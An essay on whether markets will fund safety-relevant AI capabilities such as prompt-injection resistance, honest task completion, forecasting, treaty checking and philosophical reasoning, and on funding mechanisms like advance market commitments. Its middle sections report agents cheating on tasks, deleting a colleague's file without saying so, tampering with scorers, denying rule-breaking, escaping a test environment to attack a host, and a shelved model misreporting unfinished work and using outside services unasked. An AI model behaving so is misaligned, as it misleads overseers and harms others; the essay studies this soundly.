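A safety-relevant capability makes AI less likely to cause serious harm, either because the model itself behaves better or because people can use the capability to avoid a disaster. Some of these capabilities have obvious buyers. A company that lets an AI agent read its email will pay for one that resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a message or web page so that the model obeys them. The company also wants the agent to do what staff ask and not to fake its results.

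Other capabilities have few buyers. One is skill at alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Laboratories want some of this work, but much of it has no known correct answers to check against.

| Capability | Likely buyers | How easily can someone check success? |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions and asking before going further | Nearly every business customer | Fairly easily, from records of what the model did |
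| Resisting prompt injection | Companies whose agents read email or web pages | Easily, by attacking the model |
| Finishing tasks without cheating | Customers, and laboratories that train models on graded tasks | Fairly easily, if the tester knows which tricks to look for |
| Forecasting events a few days ahead | Traders, insurers and governments | Easily, a few days later |
| Negotiating | Companies, for contracts; few buyers for agreements between countries | With difficulty, because nobody sees the better deal that the parties missed |
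| Checking that countries keep to treaties | A few governments | With difficulty, because violators hide what they do |
| Alignment research without clear answers | A few laboratories and charities | With great difficulty |
| Philosophical reasoning | Almost nobody | Experts disagree about what success is |

The ratings are rough, but most of the capabilities with few buyers are also hard to check. If they lag behind the others, that would be consistent with both the payment view and the verifiability view.

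Low demand doesn't mean that a capability is worth little. In the developer's rule, *V* leaves out the benefits to everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treaty-checking tool costs $50 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working. It would make an arms agreement possible, which is worth $10 billion to the world, but the developer could earn only $40 million by selling it to a few governments. The expected value to the developer is

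*0.3 × $40 million = $12 million*

so the developer leaves it alone. The expected benefit to the world is $3 billion, or 60 times the cost.

### Philosophy and drawing hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai notes that image generators, which at the time still gave people four or six fingers, were much worse at hands than at almost everything else. Dai suggests that future AI might similarly advance science and technology quickly while reasoning badly about philosophical questions. That could matter a great deal if, for example, people had to decide whether AI systems are conscious and deserve protection.

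Dai collected several explanations for the bad hands and checked which also apply to philosophy.

| Factor | Drawing hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Are good training examples scarce? | Yes, most hands in pictures are tiny or partly hidden | Yes, and much of what people label "philosophy" is no help |
| Is the subject a small part of the training data? | Yes | Yes |
| Can people quickly produce more good examples? | Yes, by taking photographs | No |
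| Do people understand the principles? | Yes, hand anatomy holds no deep mysteries | No |
| Can people easily recognise success? | Yes, at a glance | No |

The first two rows explain why a model might do badly at both hands and philosophy at first. The other three gave Dai reason to expect developers to solve hands eventually, but not philosophy. Image generators now draw hands well most of the time, so that part of the comparison has held up. The part about philosophy is harder to test, for the reason in the last row.

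One early remedy for badly drawn hands in AI-generated images was to add the word "hands" to the list of things the generator should leave out. It then drew fewer hands, and the remaining ones looked better. Similarly, a chatbot that avoided hard ethical questions would make fewer visible mistakes without reasoning any better.

The two problems differed in incentives as well as difficulty. Customers noticed a sixth finger immediately, and Dai found hobbyists and researchers all over the internet trying to fix the problem. Far fewer people were visibly working on AI's philosophical reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison whether philosophy lags because it is hard or because hardly anyone is trying.

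Philosophy may also have better training data than Dai allows. A published philosophy paper, like a computer program, is the work itself. A model can read thousands of papers in which one philosopher finds a flaw in another's argument, but it can't reliably learn from them who was right.

A reader of the essay raised a more basic problem, which is that philosophers may disagree about what counts as good philosophy. Analytic philosophers, who value logic and clearly stated arguments, may reject work in the style of Jacques Derrida, and Derrida's admirers may reject analytic work. A developer who hires one group as graders will get a model that the other group rejects. Dai plans to first work out what both traditions are doing, a subject called metaphilosophy, and then decide how to proceed. If there isn't time, Dai expects developers to choose the training data by their own taste.

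If a gap closes when AI reaches a stated human level, philosophy as a whole has no clear point at which its gap would close. Some philosophical skills do, because people can usually agree on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or whether an argument uses one word in two senses. A forecaster could predict progress on those skills separately, though METR found that models score philosophical arguments worse than people do, which suggests that AI still falls short even on these skills.

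Progress on the parts could create a new danger. Almost nobody relied on AI for philosophy when Dai wrote, because it was obviously bad at it. Dai worries that if models seem to improve more than they do, many people will start to trust them and be hard to dissuade.

### Forecasting and finding the truth

AI may improve faster at building things than at understanding the world, and philosophy is an extreme case of this wider problem. Lukas Finnveden discusses the problem in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress. "Epistemics" means how people find out what is true and share it.

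Finnveden counts forecasting, policy analysis, strategy and philosophy as understanding, and programming, biological research and robotics as building. He suspects, without being confident, that it would be safer for AI to improve faster at understanding than at building, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. But builders usually find out sooner whether something works, and they can use more precise mathematical models and divide a project into separate parts. Political bias also hinders them less often.

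Forecasting is the easiest kind of understanding to check, but Finnveden describes how the checks get weaker for events further in the future. For tomorrow's news, AI models can write the questions, answer them and mark the answers the next day, which gives a developer about 365 rounds of results a year. Events 1 to 12 months away provide fewer results, so researchers would compare ways of reasoning and train models to use those that work best. For events more than a year away, results come too late to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning instead, using what they had learned from the shorter-term forecasts.

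Researchers could avoid part of the delay by "past-casting", which means training a model only on old text and asking it to predict events that have since happened. This is awkward because publishers often edit old web pages, and a single later correction can reveal the outcome.

Demand for forecasting is mixed. Traders would pay for it, but Finnveden notes that organisations have been slow to adopt human forecasters who state probabilities and track their accuracy. He expects organisations to adopt AI forecasters more readily because AI developers already measure performance in numbers.

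For other skills, demand might favour the wrong version. Finnveden wants AI to be much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. But it is easier to measure whether a model has changed someone's mind than whether the new belief is true, and an advertiser would pay for a model that changes minds.

Finnveden advises potential contributors to avoid work that companies already have a huge incentive to do, such as making better general-purpose agents. He also advises against projects that more computing power will soon make unnecessary. In terms of the four views, he wants to fund work on gaps that neither payment nor general progress is likely to close.

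### Tools for avoiding disasters

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, extends the list to tools that help rival groups cooperate. An automated negotiator could look at both sides' secret limits and propose a deal without revealing them. An AI treaty inspector could confirm that a laboratory isn't making weapons, without revealing the laboratory's other secrets. The paper also includes AI that does alignment research, protects computer systems and watches for new pandemics.

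Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to produce most of the valuable tools soon after they become possible. They doubt that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades. Extra money might speed up a profitable or fashionable tool by only weeks or months, but where incentives are weak, it might speed one up by many months or even years.

That could be enough, because AI is changing so quickly. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent trend suggests, then in six months it grows by a factor of

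*2^(6 ÷ 3.6) = 3.2*

The order in which capabilities arrive matters too. Suppose that AI able to design a dangerous virus would arrive in month 27 and a system to detect such viruses in month 30. Speeding up the detector by four months would remove the three months without protection, even if the market would have built the same detector eventually.

Some of these tools could do harm. A small group might use better coordination to seize or keep power, and a tool that makes promises more believable does the same for threats.

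In its later article *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought says it is "pretty confident" that people could already build several very useful tools of this kind with current models. It says weak models were the main obstacle two years earlier, and lack of investment has since become a bigger one. This is the clearest claim that low demand is keeping these gaps open, but Forethought wants more investment and hasn't tested the claim by building the tools.

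The article also predicts that difficulty will become an obstacle again later. A tool can become fairly useful by relying on a general model's common sense. To make it excellent, developers need to know which outputs are good, and people are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified a problem or only feels satisfying.

### Cheating on tasks

If laboratories neglected everything related to safety, even safety-relevant capabilities that have buyers would make little progress. Cheating by models is a good test of this, because customers dislike it and outsiders have begun to measure it.

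In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Tampering with the scoring program also counts as cheating.

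| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models may be wrong. But chance can't explain the almost 80-fold difference between the first model and the last.

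All four developers have customers who would prefer honest agents. The low rates show that a developer can largely prevent this kind of cheating with current methods, at least in these scenarios, but ordinary customer demand didn't make every developer do so. Models vary similarly in how often they guess when they don't know an answer.

OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to reduce cheating. In July, its agents escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Four months later, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate. The payment view would predict this if embarrassment counts as an incentive, but nobody outside the company knows how much of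 the improvement came from work aimed at reducing cheating.

Laboratories also have their own reasons to prevent cheating, because it makes their evaluations unreliable and leads training to reward the wrong behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. In its cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8% (茄子, *最新安全评估报告*, 2026). When researchers asked the models whether they had broken the rules, they didn't always admit it.

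The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. If so, developers can't count on general progress to remove it.

Models rank differently on resistance to prompt injection than on cheating. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the chance of at least one of 15 different attacks succeeding was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's models do much better on this test than on cheating. Perhaps Google worked harder on it because so many people use its email and search products, but that is a guess. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't treat "safety" as a single capability that a laboratory either pays for or neglects.

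### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going beyond a task without asking, even using outside services when this might be unsafe.

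Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. That improvement may be connected to the model's problems. Training that rewards finished work teaches a model not to give up, but could also teach it not to stop for permission and to describe unfinished work as finished. OpenAI hasn't said whether this happened.

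OpenAI's decision to shelve its newest model is good evidence that the company has an incentive to avoid some unsafe behaviour, because it gave up a launch that would probably have brought in revenue. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had already advertised Astra as the state of the art in software engineering, professional work and several other fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the cancellation.

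A more capable model was less honest and less careful about its limits, so these qualities don't automatically improve with ability. This is also evidence against the simplest version of the general-progress view.

However, both failures would have annoyed paying customers. A business loses money when a model falsely reports that it has finished a job, and OpenAI could measure the problem before the launch. By contrast, a laboratory could hardly hold back a model for poor philosophical reasoning, because there is no accepted test of that skill.

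### Uneven research agents

A low success rate doesn't prove neglect either. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models to users.

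OpenAI wants help with both, and better serving code would directly reduce its costs, so lack of interest probably doesn't explain the 25%. Serving code may be harder because it has to work quickly and reliably across many machines.

These figures matter for alignment research because laboratories plan to use the same agents for it. An agent that can watch a training run for faults is as useful to a safety team as to any other. But OpenAI's figures don't show whether an agent can tell a good idea in alignment from a bad one, and agents may first learn the parts of research that are easiest to check. A laboratory could then automate much of its work on making models more capable while people still did most of the thinking about whether those models were safe.

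Finnveden's example of a model that predicts share prices illustrates one of those harder problems. The model might have learned a lot about the economy, but its developer would see only the predicted prices. Some alignment researchers are looking for ways to make a model report such knowledge honestly when nobody can check the answer. Others work on "scalable oversight", which uses AI to help people supervise models with more knowledge than they have. Laboratories already fund some of this work because they need it to train better models.

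### Predictions of the four views

The payment view predicts that cheating and prompt injection will keep falling at companies whose customers notice them. It also predicts that treaty tools and philosophical reasoning will hardly improve until somebody pays for them, and will then improve quickly.

If difficulty determines which gaps close, funding should help AI treaty inspection more than AI philosophy. An AI treaty inspector could combine skills that models already have, such as reading satellite pictures and comparing documents, so a modest budget might be enough. Philosophy has no known method for producing reliable answers, so even a large grant might achieve very little.

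The verifiability view makes the most specific predictions about the order in which capabilities will improve. Forecasts for next week should improve before forecasts for the next decade, and models should learn to find a faulty step in an argument before they can judge a whole theory. The view also predicts that a model's advice will seem to get wiser faster than it actually does, because graders can reward only what they notice.

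On the general-progress view, all these capabilities will improve without special effort, but they may come late. Suppose general progress has a 5% chance each year of closing a particular gap and nobody works on it directly. The chance that it closes within three years is

*1 − 0.95³ = 14%*

If somebody makes one serious attempt a year with a 10% chance of success, this rises to 37%. If each attempt has only a 0.5% chance, because no one knows how to grade the work, it rises to 16%.

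Delays matter more for these capabilities than for most others. Nobody is harmed if AI learns to read sundials three years after it learns to program, but a three-year delay between learning to design weapons and learning to check treaties would itself be dangerous.

Contracts and treaties could help test the views. Negotiating them takes similar skills, but companies spend far more on contracts than governments spend on treaties. If AI becomes good at negotiating contracts and nearly as good at negotiating treaties, spillover from contract work was enough to build the treaty skills. If AI remains much worse at treaties, and documents and examples are equally available for both, low demand is a likely reason.

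### Datasets, benchmarks and prizes

Someone who wants to close a neglected gap can make the work easier, for example by providing datasets, or increase the reward for doing it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of serious errors in decision-making, so that developers can train models to help people avoid them. They also want researchers to save working notes and conversations, because a finished paper leaves out most of the reasoning that led to it.

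A benchmark gives developers a score to train on and a public ranking to compete for, as clock reading has shown. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety. The company keeps the tasks private to stop developers from training on them.

Prizes work well when a judge can recognise success. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million to people who get models to break their rules, in contests that produced 8.5 million conversations. An attack either works or fails, so the company rarely has to argue about who deserves a prize.

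A prize for philosophy has the same problem as a training grader. Dai asks whether anyone can design a benchmark that motivates people to work on the subject but isn't easy to game. One partial solution builds on an experiment Finnveden proposes, in which a team deliberately trains an AI adviser to mislead people as subtly as possible and researchers see whether people notice. The organisers know which advice is false because they planted it, so they could pay a prize for any method that helps people detect it. This would reward defences against bad reasoning without requiring anyone to define good philosophy.

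### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist or isn't available in large enough quantities. Unlike a research grant, it costs the sponsor nothing if the product fails. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis.

In 2007, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to bring these vaccines to poor countries, and the scheme began in 2009. To qualify, a vaccine had to meet a published standard that included protection against three named strains and against at least 60% of the strains that caused serious disease in the target region.

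Each company promised to supply a certain number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the fund in proportion to its promise, measured against a target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each started by promising 30 million, which entitled each company to

*(30 million ÷ 200 million) × $1.5 billion = $225 million*

The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 per dose, so a company received $7 for roughly its first 64 million doses and no more than $3.50 afterwards. The higher early price helped pay for new factories, and the price limit stopped companies from charging more once countries depended on the vaccine.

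*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines under the scheme. More than 150 million children received them, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Michael Kremer helped devise this kind of commitment, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the paper also makes a useful comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and reached poor countries more slowly.

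Critics, including the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argue that the donors overpaid. Wyeth, which Pfizer bought in 2009, had sold an earlier pneumococcal vaccine in the United States since 2000, and the newer versions from Pfizer and GSK were almost ready when the scheme began. Much of the money therefore went to two large companies already earning billions from these products in rich countries. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India did not qualify until December 2019, a year before the scheme ended.

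Both sides could be right, because the commitment may have increased supply without causing much invention. Finkelstein's study of American vaccine policy similarly found that larger markets led companies to test ideas they already had. For AI, this suggests using such commitments for capabilities that already exist but aren't widely available.

Resistance to prompt injection would be a good capability for governments to pay for. Models that anyone can download did much worse on Gray Swan's test than the best closed models, and a developer that gives its model away has less to gain from making it secure. A group of governments could promise payments for each downloadable model that withstands 15 attacks at least 97% of the time, a standard the best closed models already meet. Kolter warns that attackers keep getting better, so the governments would need new attacks for every test and would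 have to repeat the tests after paying.

### When the contract can't define success

Suppose a foundation instead promises $200 million for an AI system that gives governments wise advice about the next 50 years. The foundation can't wait 50 years to check the advice, so a panel of experts decides whether a system qualifies. A developer could spend $50 million on a serious attempt with a 30% chance of success, or $5 million on a system that only sounds wise and has an 80% chance of convincing the panel. These figures are invented, and we assume the panel always recognises real success.

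| Approach | Cost | Chance of payment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt | $50 million | 30% | $10 million |
| Persuasive imitation | $5 million | 80% | $155 million |

The contract would mostly attract imitations. The serious attempt would be more profitable only if the panel rejected more than 92.5% of imitations. Doubling the prize would add $160 million to the expected profit from imitation but only $60 million to that from the serious attempt.

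Vaccine buyers had much less to fear from this, because a clinical trial shows within a few years whether vaccinated children fall ill less often, however persuasive the company is. Where no such test exists, a sponsor may do better to fund researchers for several years and have independent critics examine their work. The sponsor then loses the main advantage of an advance commitment, which is paying only for success. The sponsor must also choose good researchers, which is difficult in a field where experts disagree about what good work is.

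### Legal duties

A law can create an incentive where there are no customers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks and report serious incidents. A legal limit on cheating rates would matter most to companies at the bottom of Gray Swan's ranking, since those at the top would probably already meet it.

Vague goals cause the same problem in laws as in contracts. If a law required models to pass an ethics exam, developers would build models that pass it but don't necessarily behave more ethically. The old American sulphur rules similarly led to cheaper equipment but not cleaner smoke.

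A law can require a procedure more easily than it can require good philosophical reasoning. It could make a laboratory give outside reviewers access to a model before release, or have people approve certain decisions. These procedures wouldn't improve a model's reasoning, but they could limit the damage when it is poor. They could also raise demand for tools that help reviewers, which have almost no market today.

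### If the market would have paid anyway

In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought raises an objection to its own proposal. Market forces may outweigh a charity's spending or cancel it out. If companies are already pursuing the best opportunities, there may be little left to speed up. If a charity funds something useful, companies may respond by spending less on it. And as AI takes over more research, anyone may soon be able to repeat the charity's work at almost no cost.

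Companies can offset a donation by cutting their own spending, but only up to the amount they had planned to spend. Suppose they plan to spend $100 million on forecasting tools and $1 million on treaty tools, and a charity gives $10 million for each type of tool. The companies could cut their forecasting budget by $10 million, leaving total spending on forecasting tools unchanged. They could cut their treaty budget by at most $1 million, so total spending on treaty tools would rise by at least $9 million.

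Forethought relies partly on this difference in its reply, since it recommends tools that the market rewards little. It also argues that companies may take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead could be enough if it comes at a critical time. A successful early version could also attract investment by showing that the tool works.

The reply is convincing for treaty tools and other projects that developers could build with current methods. It is weaker for philosophy and the hardest alignment research. Companies spend so little there that they are unlikely to displace a charity's spending. But they stay away because there is no clear test, and that also makes it hard for the charity to buy anything useful.

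Technical change is another risk. Deep learning made earlier translation programs obsolete, and a new model could do the same to a tool that a charity has spent years adapting to an old one. Forethought therefore prefers good datasets, which can help train several generations of models. It also favours work that depends on people, such as recording how researchers discuss a problem, because more computing power won't speed it up much. Those discussions have to be recorded as they happen, whereas a laboratory may be able to rewrite a negotiation program in an afternoon in 2028.
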